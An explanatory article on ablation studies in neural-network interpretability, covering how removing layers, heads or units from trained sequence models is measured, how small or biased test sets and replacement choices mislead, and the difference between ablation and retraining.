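# Inferring what parts of sequence models do by ablation, and how small test sets mislead

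## What ablation is and what it measures

Ablation means disabling one part, or component, of a trained neural network and running the network again, without further training, to see what it can no longer do. A component may be as large as a layer or as small as a single number. The method comes from neuroscience. In a lesion study, as *Causal Abstraction* (2023) describes it, researchers damage a region of the brain, and if some behaviour then fails, they assume the region helped produce it.

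Engineers also use "ablation" for a different experiment, in which they train a new network without the component and compare it with the original. *Detection Transformers Under the Knife* (2025) notes that such comparisons are often used to justify a design choice after the fact and do little to explain how the network works internally. The two experiments can give very different results. Tian (2026), in *Beyond receptive fields*, removed blocks from trained networks that label genome sequences, then trained new networks without those blocks. The blocks looked 8.3 times as valuable under removal as under retraining on simulated genomes, and 16.1 times as valuable on real ones. The removed blocks contained normalization layers, which rescale activity using averages over the whole sequence and so pass on information about distant positions. A network trained without the blocks gets that information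 from its remaining normalization layers. Removing a component from a trained network therefore measures how much that network relies on it, which may be far more than the task requires.

### A layer that seems to do the reasoning

In *Layer Importance for Mathematical Reasoning is Forged in Pre-Training*, Nepal, Shrestha and colleagues (2025) removed each layer in turn from Qwen2.5-7B, a 28-layer language model from Alibaba. They set all of the layer's attention and feed-forward weights to zero, which in effect skips the layer by passing its input on unchanged. They tested each modified model on 1,000 grade-school word problems from GSM8K and 500 harder problems from MATH500. Without layer 1, the model could not write coherent text. Without layer 23, it still wrote fluently, but its maths scores collapsed. Across Qwen and Meta's Llama-3.1-8B, removing what they call critical layers cut maths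 accuracy by 60 to 80%. On 1,000 trivia questions, the largest drop from removing any single layer was only 10 to 30%. They concluded that mathematical reasoning takes place in specific layers.

Several inferences lie between the falling score and that conclusion:

- The drop would recur on other problems of the same sort.
- These problems are a fair stand-in for mathematical reasoning.
- The model fails because it lacks what layer 23 computes, and not because later layers now receive input unlike anything they met in training. (This depends partly on the replacement value, meaning whatever the experimenter puts where the component's output was.)
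- The damage is particular to maths. The trivia questions are there to test this.
- What the layer contributes is reasoning, and not something else that maths problems happen to need.

The last of these looks the shakiest. Nepal and colleagues print one answer from Qwen with layer 23 removed, to a question about how long a girl who reads 8 pages in 20 minutes will take to read 120. The damaged model has the right plan: it works out her pages per minute, divides 120 by that rate and converts the minutes to hours. But it calculates 120/0.4 as 2,400 instead of 300, then converts 2,400 minutes to 30 hours instead of 40. Llama without layer 15 also sets out the right steps but calculates 20/8 as 4. Two answers are too few to settle the question, but they fit a layer that helps with arithmetic at least as well as they fit one that helps with reasoning. A score that counts only correct final answers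 cannot distinguish between the two.

*Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* shows the same unjustified inference in a system that engineers understand completely. The experimenters disabled the transistors of an old game processor one at a time and checked whether each game still started. Disabling some transistors stopped exactly one game, so someone might call one of them a "Donkey Kong transistor". The authors call that finding "grossly misleading" because the transistors implement simple functions, such as adding, that one game happens to need at that point and another does not.

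Huang (2026), in *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?*, ranks such claims from weakest to strongest: correlation, decodability (some information can be read from the component's activity), an intervention effect, a specific causal contribution, and a mechanistic role. The collapse in maths scores is an intervention effect. The trivia comparison is meant to show a specific causal contribution, and "this layer does reasoning" is a claim about a mechanistic role.

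### The parts that researchers remove

A sequence model is a network that takes as input an ordered list of items, such as words, DNA bases or game moves. Language models are the best-known kind. They split text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and at each position compute a probability for every possible next token.

Most language models are transformers. A transformer keeps a list of numbers, a vector, for each position in the text. GPT-2 small, an OpenAI model from 2019 that researchers still use because it is cheap to run, keeps 768 numbers per position. Each layer reads these vectors and adds something to them:

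h(l+1) = h(l) + f(h(l))

Here h(l) is the vectors that enter layer l, and f is what that layer computes. Each layer adds to a running total instead of overwriting it, so researchers call the total the residual stream. The addition also makes it workable to skip a layer. If f is set to zero, h(l+1) equals h(l), and the next layer still receives vectors of the right size that contain everything the earlier layers added.

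Inside a layer, f has two parts. The attention block moves information between positions, and the feed-forward block then transforms each position's vector separately. In the attention block every position produces a query, a key and a value. The match between one position's query and another's key determines how much of the other's value flows in:

Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ/√d) V

where d is the length of a key and softmax turns the matches into weights that sum to one. One such weight is an attention entry. A layer runs several of these operations in parallel, each with its own queries, keys and values, and each is an attention head. GPT-2 small has 12 heads in each of 12 layers, 144 in all. As Kadem and Zheng (2026), in *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention*, point out, the heads compute independently, so an experimenter can switch one off and leave the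 others in the same layer running.

That works only if the experimenter ablates a head's output before it is mixed with the others. A matrix mixes the outputs of all the heads before the result joins the residual stream. Huang found existing code that zeroed a head-sized slice after this mixing, and so removed a mix of contributions from all twelve heads. The effects it measured had almost no correlation with those of a correct ablation (0.057), and the two methods' lists of the five most important heads had no head in common.

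Other sequence models carry information forward in a different way. A recurrent layer reads one position at a time and keeps a memory, its state, which it updates at every step from the previous state and the new input. A state-space layer does this with an update that is linear in the state:

s(t) = A s(t−1) + B x(t), with output y(t) = C s(t)

where x(t) is the input at step t and A, B and C are matrices, which in some designs depend on the input. There are no attention heads to remove here. The natural target is a channel, one coordinate of the state or of the layer's activity, and ablating it can erase something that the model has held in memory over many steps.

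A policy is a network that chooses actions. At each step it receives an observation and outputs an action, and the environment returns a numerical reward. Reinforcement learning adjusts the network so that it collects more reward over time. Policies can contain any of the layers above. The test item, or independent unit of evaluation, is usually a question or document for a language model and a rollout, one run from start to end, for a policy. The steps within a rollout are not independent because each action changes what the policy observes next.

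### The ablation effect

Write M for the intact model, M∖A for the same model with component A ablated, and s(M, x) for the model's score on input x, for instance 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The ablation effect is

Δ = E[s(M∖A, x) − s(M, x)]

where E is the average over a stated population of inputs. If a higher score is better, a harmful ablation gives a negative Δ. Conventions vary: Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, take the same difference but score by loss, a measure of error, so for them harm is positive, while Huang subtracts in the opposite order. Where a model picks its words partly at random, as in the experiments of Nepal and colleagues, the average also runs over that randomness.

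Nobody can run a model on every grade-school maths problem that anyone might write. Researchers take n test items and compute

Δ̂ = (1/n) Σ [s(M∖A, xᵢ) − s(M, xᵢ)]

which is an estimate of Δ. Published results usually consist of Δ̂, while the claims attached to them are about Δ, often for a population that the authors never state.

*Certified Interventional Fidelity* (Asiaee, 2026) argues for first stating the population of both inputs and interventions. One of its experiments compared a digit-recognizing network with compressed versions of itself by replacing some internal values with values from another image and checking whether the two networks still gave the same answer. One compressed version agreed with the original on an estimated 98.4% of trials when each value had a 10% chance of being replaced, but on only 55.9% when the chance was 50%. These figures are averages over different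 populations of interventions, so quoting either without its population tells the reader very little. Asiaee adds that even a well-calibrated interval around such an average certifies only that metric on that distribution, and doesn't show that the metric captures the mechanism of interest.

### Too few items, and the wrong items

An estimate can miss its target in two ways. Let P be the population that the claim is about and Q the population from which the test items really came. Then

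Δ̂ − Δ(P) = [Δ̂ − Δ(Q)] + [Δ(Q) − Δ(P)]

The first bracket is sampling error, which comes from the chance selection of items for the test set. For independent items, its typical size is proportional to 1/√n. The second bracket is bias, which does not depend on n, so adding more items of the same kind reduces only the sampling error.

Sampling error alone can make a layer look special. Suppose that all 28 layers of a model matter equally, and that skipping any one of them gives each correct answer a 10% chance of becoming wrong. A researcher tests every layer on ten questions that the intact model gets right. Skipping a given layer has a 35% chance of changing no answers, which makes the layer look idle, and a 7% chance of changing three or more, which makes it look important. The researcher should therefore expect about two of the 28 layers to look important, even though all of them matter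 equally. With 1,000 questions, the standard error of each measured drop is about one percentage point, and differences this large disappear.

How much a small test set misleads depends on how much the effect of ablation varies from item to item, and it often varies a lot. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (2025) reports high variability in estimated causal importance even across inputs from the same distribution. The number of items needed also depends on the claim. Huang ranked GPT-2 small's 144 heads on 100 synthetic word-copying examples and again on another 100, and the two rankings were nearly identical (a rank correlation of 0.974), so 100 examples were enough for the ranking. They were too few to show whether the top five heads mattered more for copying than for arithmetic. The difference was 0.139 nats, a unit of log-probability, in the first run and 0.056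 in a rerun with 500 examples, and in neither run did it clearly exceed the difference for randomly chosen heads.

A biased test set can hide a unit's importance. In *Ablation Studies in Artificial Neural Networks*, Meyes, Lu and colleagues (2019) trained a small classifier of handwritten digits, with 20 units in its first hidden layer, and tested it on 10,000 images. Ablating unit 12 lowered overall accuracy by 44.5 percentage points, but accuracy fell by more than 80 points on the digits 1, 4, 7 and 9 and by less than 10 on 0, 2, 3 and 5. A test set containing only 0, 2, 3 and 5 would have made the unit look minor, even with a million more images of those digits to make the estimate precise.

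The maths results have this second kind of problem. Sampling error cannot explain a 60 to 80% fall on 1,500 questions. But GSM8K questions generally require both arithmetic and reasoning, so testing another 10,000 would not show which of the two layer 23 supports. Questions that need several steps of inference but no calculation would be more informative.

The test conditions can also introduce bias. In *What does RL improve for Visual Reasoning?*, Li, Li and Zhou (2026) skipped layers one at a time in Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a related model that also accepts images. They located most of its reasoning in the last third of the layers, again from scores on GSM8K and MATH500, but they cut every answer off after 128 tokens. Many step-by-step solutions are longer than that, and damage to the model can make them longer still. The faulty answer that Nepal and colleagues print is more than twice as long as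 the intact model's. Removing a layer could therefore lower the score only because the answers became too long, and the layer would be mistaken for one involved in reasoning. Li and colleagues are more careful in their appendix, where they write that high sensitivity shows necessity under the intervention, "not sufficiency or exclusive responsibility".

Changing the test items can also change conclusions about a whole model. Earlier work used existing benchmarks and averaged over all the tokens of each answer. It found that skipping later layers affects a model's predictions less than skipping earlier ones, and found no sign that models use the later layers to combine intermediate results. *Do Transformers Use their Depth Adaptively?* (2026) used short stories about family relations, in which the experimenter sets the number of steps and the answer is a single token, and reached partly different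 conclusions. Because the scoring changed along with the items, the items alone may not explain the disagreement.

### From brains to networks

Lesion experiments go back to the nineteenth century, when the French physiologist Pierre Flourens removed parts of animals' nervous systems and recorded what the animals could no longer do. Allen Newell, a founder of artificial intelligence, applied the word "ablation" to computer systems in a 1974 tutorial on speech recognition. By the 1980s researchers were also damaging artificial neural networks. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) says these early studies focused on general properties, especially graceful degradation, in which performance declines gradually as damage accumulates.

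Research into what particular units in modern networks do took off in the late 2010s. In *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018) held single units of image classifiers at a fixed value and measured the loss. They found that a unit's selectivity, how strongly it prefers one class of image, was a poor guide to its importance. The correlation between the two was 0.095 in a digit classifier and −0.428 in networks trained on small colour photographs. *Understanding deep learning through neuron deletion*, a plain-language account by Morcos and Barrett (2018), reports that "cat neurons" mattered no more than neurons with no obvious preference. These results were an early warning against inferring a unit's function from its activity without intervening. In 2019, according to Kadem and Zheng, Michel and colleagues zeroed the 144 attention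 heads of the language model BERT one by one and found that most contributed very little.

These early studies used networks that are tiny by current standards, but one already based a strong claim about function on a handful of test items. In *Ablation of a Robot's Brain*, Lillian, Meyes and Meisen (2018) studied a policy that guides a metal loop along a bent wire without letting the two touch. They trained it five times from scratch, divided the neurons of its second-to-last layer into ten groups, zeroed each group in turn and recorded how the steering commands changed on 24 images. The changes fell into six clusters that recurred across most of the training runs, and they concluded that the network "exhibits clear localization of function". They asked for larger datasets in future work, which would reduce the sampling error, but more still images would not have shown whether a damaged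 policy could still get the loop to the end of a wire. Each removal also pushed the commands in the same direction whatever the image showed, which may reflect little more than the loss of a few terms from a sum.

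## Choosing what to remove and which claim the removal tests

When Nepal and colleagues removed layer 23 from Qwen2.5-7B, the model's maths scores collapsed. "Layer 23 is responsible for maths" could mean at least four things, and the table gives the result we would expect in this model if each were true.

| Claim about layer 23 | Expected result | Result that would refute it |
|---|---|---|
| Maths needs it (necessity) | Ablating it lowers maths scores more than ablating a comparable layer | Maths scores hold up without it |
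| It is enough for maths (sufficiency) | Maths survives when the experimenter ablates everything outside a small set that includes the layer | Maths fails with only that set intact |
| It serves maths in particular (specificity) | Ablating it lowers maths scores and spares other tasks | Other tasks suffer about as much |
| It performs a named computation, such as addition | Giving it the output it would have for a different sum changes the answer to match that sum | The answer stays the same, or changes in some unrelated way |

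A fall in the maths score bears directly only on necessity. The other claims need further experiments.

### Necessity and sufficiency

Removing any large part of a network does some harm, so even for necessity a lower score is weak evidence by itself. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, correct for this by also ablating a random set of components of the same size and type. For a circuit, a set of components said to carry out some behaviour, they compute

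necessity = (accuracy without the random set − accuracy without the circuit) / accuracy of the intact model

If the intact model scores 80%, the random removal leaves 70% and removing the circuit leaves 30%, necessity is (70 − 30)/80, or 0.5.

A component can fail a test of necessity even though the model uses it, because another pathway may carry the same information. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026) concludes that necessity and sufficiency hold only relative to the interventions and contexts tested.

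*Retrieval and competition* (2026), a study of a model that reads protein sequences, tests sufficiency directly by zeroing everything except a proposed circuit and checking whether the behaviour survives. A milder test is activation patching, which copies a component's activity from one run of the model into another. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) describes two directions for it. Suppose one prompt asks for the capital of France and another for the capital of Japan. In noising, the experimenter runs the France prompt but gives one component the value it had on the Japan prompt. If the model no longer answers "Paris", the original value was necessary for that answer. In denoising, the experimenter runs the Japan prompt but gives the component its value from the France prompt. If "Paris" appears, that value was sufficient to switch the answer with the rest of the network still working.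 This is much weaker than showing that the component could find the answer alone. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) points out that other components may also be able to switch the answer, and recommends testing both directions.

Patching can even succeed through a route that the intact model never uses. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* describes a case in which Makelov and colleagues (2024) patched a direction in the model's activity that combined two parts. The first tracked the concept but had no effect on the output, and the second could affect the output but was normally inactive. The patch passed the signal from the first part to the second, which changed the answer. This shows that the patch can control the answer, but not how the model normally produces it.

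The connections necessary for a behaviour can also be far fewer than those sufficient to produce it. *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026) ranked the connections between components in four models by their importance to a task about animacy. Ablating the top 20 reduced faithfulness, a measure of how much of the original behaviour remains, to below 0.1 in every model. The circuits that could sustain the behaviour were often far larger. A short list of necessary connections is therefore a poor guide to how much of the network takes part.

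### Specificity and dissociations

Testing specificity takes at least two tasks, and preferably two components. Suppose a model scores 80% on both arithmetic and trivia, and a researcher ablates component A and then, separately, component B. Three possible outcomes are:

| Outcome | Arithmetic without A | Trivia without A | Arithmetic without B | Trivia without B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General damage | 40% | 41% | 46% | 45% |
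| Single dissociation | 40% | 78% | 79% | 80% |
| Double dissociation | 40% | 78% | 79% | 42% |

If both components support something that every task needs, such as writing legible text, removing either one should harm every task. In a single dissociation, removing A harms arithmetic and spares trivia. This could happen because A does arithmetic, or because arithmetic is easier to disrupt. For example, if an ablation gives every written step a 10% chance of going wrong, a one-step answer will be right 90% of the time and an eight-step answer only 43% of the time. Nepal and colleagues' comparison of word problems with trivia is open to the objection that word problems are simply easier to disrupt. Finding a layer whose removal harmed trivia and spared maths would largely answer that objection.

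Scores near the top or bottom of their range can produce the same illusion. Suppose an ablation lowers the log-odds of a correct answer, ln(p/(1 − p)), by 3 on every question. On an easy task where the model starts at log-odds of 6, accuracy falls from 99.8% to 95.3%. On a harder task where it starts at 1, accuracy falls from 73% to 12%. The easy task looks almost unaffected because of a ceiling effect. A floor effect hides damage when scores start near chance. With four answer options, guessing scores 25% on average, so if the intact model scores 30%, even an ablation that reduces it to guessing lowers its expected score by only five points.

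Tian's genome experiments contain a floor effect of this kind. Removing blocks from the trained networks cost 31 points on the easiest simulated genomes and 23 on the hardest, which makes the blocks look less important for the hard ones. But the intact networks scored 99.8% on the easiest and 75.9% on the hardest, and guessing gives 50%. The damaged networks therefore kept about 37% of their above-chance accuracy on the easiest genomes and only 12% on the hardest. Tian recommends comparing this share, which he names retention:

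retention = (accuracy after removal − chance) / (intact accuracy − chance)

He reports retention only where the intact model is at least 20 points above chance, because otherwise the denominator is too small. Retention accounts for the floor but not the ceiling.

Graded scores, such as the margin by which a model prefers the right answer, help with both, but a unit of margin on one task may not equal a unit on another. *Reading Without a Reader* (2026) used graded scores to test whether removing single components harms comprehension and production differently. It withdrew its index for comparing the two harms at each component because the data did not determine the index's scale.

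A double dissociation is harder to explain away. Suppose ablations differ only in how much general damage they do, and scores on both tasks fall as damage grows. In the bottom row of the table, the arithmetic score is 40% without A and 79% without B, so removing A must have done more damage. The trivia score should then also be lower without A, but it is 78% without A and 42% without B. Differences in difficulty, ceiling or floor can't produce that reversal, although sampling error can if the test sets are small.

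Researchers still dispute what a real double dissociation shows. *Multilevel Interpretability Of Artificial Neural Networks* (2024) takes it to suggest a clear separation of function. Neuropsychologists have long drawn that conclusion about patients. Because damage to Broca's area impairs producing speech and damage to Wernicke's area impairs understanding it, they infer that the two areas must be fairly independent. According to *Neuropsychological assessment methodology revisited*, critics have extensively attacked the assumption of separate modules on which this inference classically rests. *Systemic neuropsychology* cites simulations in which networks without separable modules produced double dissociations. It is safer to conclude that the two tasks rely on the two components to different degrees.

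*Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (2026) reports the largest test of this sort in language models. Its experiments ablated the neurons selective for each of 46 tasks in six models and measured the effect on every other task, 2,070 pairs in all. Ablating neurons selective for a language task cut performance on other language tasks by 20.4% and on tasks from other domains by less than 0.5%. Without the language neurons, the models made grammatical errors but mostly reasoned soundly, while without the neurons for physical reasoning, they wrote well-formed sentences that reached wrong conclusions. These errors are better evidence than the scores alone, because a difference in difficulty would not explain why the kind of error depended on which neurons were removed.

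### The transistors that only one game needs

An ablation can show that a part is specific to one task only relative to the other tasks tested. Jonas and Kording's 2017 paper, *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, shows how badly this can mislead. They simulated the MOS 6502, the processor of the Apple I, with all 3,510 of its switching transistors, and treated three games, Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall, as its behaviours. They disabled one transistor at a time by forcing its input high, which left it permanently on, and counted a behaviour as lost if the processor failed to draw that game's first frame.

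| Effect of disabling the transistor | Number of transistors |
|---|---|
| All three games still start | 1,565 |
| One game fails | 186 |
| Two games fail | 200 |
| All three games fail | 1,560 |

(The published counts add up to one more than the number of transistors.)

The 186 transistors belong to general-purpose parts such as adders, although by the usual logic each would count as necessary for one game and specific to it. A transistor that looks specific to Donkey Kong would stop looking so if the start-up code of a fourth game also needed it. In effect, the study has a test set of three programs, which is far too few to establish what a transistor is for. Repeating the runs would not help, because the simulation is deterministic.

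Jonas and Kording write that the lesions could have been more informative if they had been able to make the processor perform the same mathematical operation at every step. Krakauer, Ghazanfar and colleagues (2017), in *Neuroscience Needs Behavior*, object more strongly to the behaviours. They don't count the processor running for ten seconds with nobody playing as behaviour. They would first work out what playing the game requires, such as tracking positions on the screen, keeping score and responding to the joystick, then look for the parts of the chip that meet each requirement. They also complain that researchers often restate a causal result as if it were an explanation, by writing that a circuit "is involved in" or "underlies" a behaviour.

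Better tasks would make lesions more informative, but a lesion still would not test whether a component performs a particular computation. *Causal Abstraction* gives a precise reason. A model of an ablation needs only three variables: an input, an output and a switch for whether the component is on. The claims "this component adds" and "this component carries the sum to the next component" can both fit the same switch. To tell them apart, an experimenter has to set the component to particular values and check that the output changes as it would under the proposed computation.

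### How much to remove at once

Fakhar and Hilgetag (2022), in *Systematic perturbation of an artificial neural network*, replied to the microprocessor study by making finer lesions and combining them. They evolved a tiny network to play Space Invaders. It averaged 337 points, against 148 for random play, so it had learned the game only moderately well. They then removed its neurons and connections, first one at a time and then in many random combinations.

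Cutting the loop from neuron 0 back to itself did more damage than cutting any other single connection, yet silencing the whole neuron, with that loop and its ten other connections, did almost none. With 512 samples per removal, this difference is unlikely to be due to chance. The network's wiring explains it better. Neuron 0 stands for the action "do nothing", and the loop is necessary only while that neuron is present, because it keeps the neuron's activity down. Without the loop, another input drives neuron 0 so high that the player stands still and gets shot. If the whole neuron is silenced, the player can never choose to stand still, and the game goes on much as before.

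To rank the parts, Fakhar and Hilgetag calculated each one's Shapley value, which is the average effect of removing it across many combinations of other removals. By this measure, neuron 0 was the most important neuron and its loop the most important connection. Because the average includes many heavily damaged networks, it does not measure how much the intact network depends on each part. Fakhar and Hilgetag acknowledge that it also does not identify what a part computes, which they learned by observing the neurons' activity.

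In language models, larger units combine more functions. Li and Subramani compared two sizes of unit in five models and on six tasks, from addition to science questions. The larger units were attention heads and whole feed-forward blocks (234 to 1,188 per model), and the smaller ones were single neurons inside the feed-forward blocks (at least 229,000 per model). For each of 1,000 examples, they selected the 10% of units with the highest estimated importance. The units selected in at least half of the examples became the task's circuit. They then set those units to zero and scored the model on 200 other examples. Their specificity gap is the drop in a task's score from ablating its own circuit minus the average drop from ablating the other tasks' circuits.

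For circuits of heads and blocks, ablating the task's own circuit lowered accuracy by only 0.7 or 5.4 percentage points more than ablating another task's circuit, depending on how importance was estimated. For circuits of neurons, the gap was 29.4 or 26.8 points. An accuracy measured on 200 questions has a standard error of up to 3.5 points, so a gap of 0.7 points for one model and task would mean little, but these gaps are averages over 30 combinations of model and task.

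Circuits made of neurons, the smaller units, were specific to their tasks but left out most of the neurons that the importance estimates selected on a typical example. The median share of an example's selected units that belonged to the task's circuit was 3.9% or 4.5% with neurons, compared with 88.6% or 78.4% with heads and blocks.

Much of the overlap between tasks comes from the feed-forward blocks. In Llama-3.2-3B, all six circuits shared 17 components, 14 of which were feed-forward blocks. Li and Subramani acknowledge that the method may not be at fault, since the model may really reuse the same components for many tasks. Either way, skipping a whole layer removes a feed-forward block along with every attention head in the layer. A layer therefore probably doesn't have a function of its own, and a claim that it does needs strong evidence.

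Ablating a smaller component can also make it look unused, since a single head may be redundant. Tian removed blocks in groups because the loss from removing one block can be near zero even where the task depends on the blocks together. Findings for a group don't transfer to its members either. *Language Impairment as a Lens onto Large Language Models* (2026) describes sets of heads whose removal made models produce answers resembling those of people with language disorders such as aphasia. The sets for two tasks, one about Cinderella and one about a sandwich, had more heads in common than chance would give. But ablating only the shared heads did not produce the impairment on either task in any of the seven pairs of sets that had heads in common.

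### When the removal takes something else with it

Even a well-chosen unit may contain more than the function of interest. Tian's networks label each position in a 4,096-position stretch of a genome by which of two populations it came from. Their convolutions combine neighbouring positions, reaching 9 positions with one block and 2,049 with nine. The later blocks therefore seem to provide the network's long-range context, and the obvious way to test this is to remove them.

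Each block also contains normalization layers. These compute

z(t) = γ (x(t) − μ)/σ + β

where x(t) is the activity at position t, γ and β are learned constants, and μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the activity. If the layer takes μ and σ over the whole sequence, every position affects every output. Each effect is tiny, but together they are large. Adding the same amount to every x(t) leaves z(t) unchanged, so the effects of all the other positions must exactly cancel the effect of position t itself.

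In these data, the label rarely changes along a sequence, and about three quarters of the sequences have the same label from end to end, so a rough average over the sequence is nearly all the context a network needs. On the easiest simulated genomes, a single-block network reached 96% accuracy with whole-sequence normalization and 72% when it normalized each position separately.

Removing the later blocks from a trained network therefore cuts part of this second path too. On simulated genomes it cost 35.1 points of accuracy, while training a network that never had the blocks cost 4.2. On real genomes the costs were 29.2 and 1.8 points. Those are the losses behind the ratios of 8.3 and 16.1. To check that normalization was the cause, Tian changed only the type of normalization and kept the task, the data and the rest of the design fixed:

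| Normalization | Whole-sequence path at test time | Points lost by ablation | Points lost by retraining without the blocks | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | No | 42.5 | 37.4 | 1.1 |
| Per position | No | 43.7 | 37.4 | 1.2 |
| Batch | No | 46.6 | 36.9 | 1.3 |
| Instance | Yes | 41.7 | 4.2 | 9.8 |
| Group | Yes | 41.0 | 4.5 | 9.1 |

The ablation losses are nearly the same in every row, so a reader cannot tell from that column alone which networks need the blocks' reach and which can get the context elsewhere.

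Ablation also falsely made harder problems appear to rely far more on distant positions. In a test that removed fewer blocks, retention fell from 0.79 on the easiest genomes to 0.28 on the hardest. With retraining, retention fell only from 0.97 to 0.90.

These results are based on three training runs per condition, and the real genomes come from one chromosome and one pair of populations, so the exact ratios may not generalize. The path is also uncommon, because transformers usually normalize each position separately. Only two of the 13 published sequence-labelling models Tian checked had it. For models that do, he suggests training one more network with per-position normalization and repeating the ablation. If the conclusion changes, the original figure partly reflected the normalization.

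### Ablation and retraining measure different things

Retraining a model without a component and ablating the component from a trained model test different claims about its importance. Retraining measures how well training can do when the component was never there, and the new network may solve the task in another way. An engineer deciding whether to include the blocks in the next design needs the retraining result, but explaining how an existing model reaches its answers requires ablation, because the retrained network is a different model.

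The two have also disagreed outside the study of components. *A benchmark for interpretability methods in deep neural networks* (Hooker et al., 2019) compared methods that estimate which input features matter most to a network. One can test such a method by deleting the features it selects and measuring the loss. But a network that wasn't trained on inputs with pieces missing may fail because such inputs are unfamiliar, even if the missing pieces carried little information. Tian recounts that retraining after the deletion overturned the ranking of the methods.

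Ablation causes the same problem inside the model, because later layers receive activations that never occurred in training. Retraining solves this for Tian's small networks, but for layer 23 of Qwen2.5-7B it would mean training another language model from scratch, and the result would describe that model instead of Qwen. To learn what Qwen itself relies on, researchers have to make the later layers' input less unusual in some other way, starting with the choice of what to put in the missing layer's place.

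## Choosing what to put in the removed component's place

Ablating a component does not leave a gap in the network. Later layers still read some value from the place where its output was, and the experimenter has to choose that value. Write A(x) for the component's output on input x, and M_A(x, a) for the model's output when the experimenter runs it on x but sets the component's output to a. There are six common choices:

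| Replacement | Value of a | Question |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | Can the model manage if the component adds nothing? |
| Layer skip | 0 for everything the layer adds, so h(l+1) = h(l) | Can later layers work from what earlier layers wrote? |
| Dataset mean | E[A(X′)], the average over a reference set | Does it matter that the output varies with the input? |
| Resampling | A(x′), for another input x′ drawn at random | Does the model need the output for this input in particular? |
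| Counterfactual patch | A(π(x)), where π(x) is x with one detail changed | Does the component carry that detail? |
| Optimal constant | a* = argmin E[L(M_A(X, a), M(X))] | How well could the model do with no information from the component? |

Zero ablation is the easiest to run. Keng and Sun (2026), in *Domain-Specific Jargon in Large Language Models*, multiply the output of each attention head and feed-forward block by a gate that they set to 0 or 1. Zeroing one head of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct lowered its accuracy at choosing definitions of medical terms by 6.5 points on 1,495 questions. Zeroing any one of ten randomly chosen components never lowered it by more than 0.2 points. They tried no other replacement, so the 6.5-point drop may have come from losing information about the term, or only from losing a constant that later layers rely on.

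Researchers who replace a component's output with zero still have to choose which positions in the text to zero. Keng and Sun zero the output at every position. Li and Janson zero it everywhere except at the start-of-text marker, because the marker's value is the same for every prompt and heads often attend to it when nothing else in the text is relevant.

A layer skip, which Nepal and colleagues used on layer 23, is zero ablation of everything that a layer adds.

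In mean ablation, the experimenter records the component's outputs on a reference set and inserts their average on every test input. Resampling instead inserts a single recorded output, which the component produced, but on a different input.

A counterfactual patch is noising with the replacement value taken from a closely matched input. For example, GPT-2 small completes "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave the apple to" with "John". The matched prompt has the same wording but different names, so the patched value still contains the information the two prompts share. Li and Janson therefore call this a partial ablation. In a total ablation, such as zero, mean, resampling or the optimal constant, the replacement is independent of the input. To find the optimal constant, they start from the mean and adjust it by gradient descent to bring the ablated model's predictions as close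 as possible to the intact model's.

### Why an unusual value breaks other components

Li and Janson distinguish two kinds of damage from replacing a component's output. Deletion is the loss of the information about the input that the output carried. Spoofing is the effect of false information in the replacement, which can make the model process the input as if it were a different one or put later layers into a state that never arose in training.

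Setting a component's output to zero can disrupt later computation even when that output carries no information about the input. Suppose a head adds 5 to one coordinate of the residual stream on every input. Another component adds a useful signal u, between 2 and 4, to the same coordinate, and a later neuron computes max(0, u + 5 − 6). In the intact model, the neuron's output rises with u from 1 to 3. If the experimenter zeroes the head, the neuron computes max(0, u − 6), which is always 0, so its output no longer reflects u even though the head never carried that signal. Replacing the head's output with its mean, which is 5, changes nothing.

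In *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference*, García-Carrasco, Maté and Trujillo (2024) removed components from GPT-2 small one at a time, checking whether the model could still predict the last letter of a three-letter acronym. When they replaced the removed heads' outputs with their means, they kept only two of the 144 heads, along with all the feed-forward blocks, and still got 100% accuracy on their validation set. When they used zeros instead, accuracy collapsed once they had removed more than about 20% of the parameters, and results varied more between runs.

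For this task, then, most heads can be replaced with their mean output but not with zero. But all the prompts followed one template, so the mean could keep everything they had in common. A head that signalled "an acronym comes next" would write nearly the same thing on every prompt, so mean ablation would make it look unimportant. García-Carrasco and colleagues also note that the acronym circuit uses information about position from heads outside it. Some of the extra damage from zeroing is therefore probably a real loss of information.

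Replacing a component's output with its mean can also be disruptive. Kousar and Zia (2026), in *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision*, studied image classifiers that combine state-space and attention layers. For each block, they took the change that mean ablation makes to the residual stream, shuffled its coordinates and added the shuffled version instead. The shuffled change has the same size and enters at the same place, but it is no longer aligned with what the block computed. On 50,000 images, it did almost exactly as much harm as the real ablation. The 90% interval for the difference, averaged over the blocks of the smallest model, was −0.044 to +0.016 percentage points. In DeiT-Small, which uses only attention, real ablations did up to 4.2 points more harm than shuffled ones, so the test can detect a loss of content. However, removing a block from the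 smallest MambaVision model lowers accuracy by only 0.34 points on average, so there is little damage to explain.

### A worked example

Suppose a component outputs 10 on 80% of inputs and 20 on the other 20%. The rest of the model passes this value on unchanged, and the loss is the absolute difference from the intact model's output.

| Replacement | Calculation | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 20 | 12 |
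| Mean (12) | 0.8 × 2 + 0.2 × 8 | 3.2 |
| Resampling | 0.32 × 10, since 32% of draws give the wrong value | 3.2 |
| Optimal constant (10) | 0.8 × 0 + 0.2 × 10 | 2 |

The loss from a counterfactual patch depends on how the inputs are paired. If every input that gives 10 is paired with one that gives 20, and vice versa, the loss is 10 on every input. If the pairs differ only in something the component ignores, the loss is 0.

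Zero and the optimal constant contain equally little information about the input, but replacing the component with zero hurts performance six times as much. By Li and Janson's reasoning, spoofing accounts for all of the extra 10.

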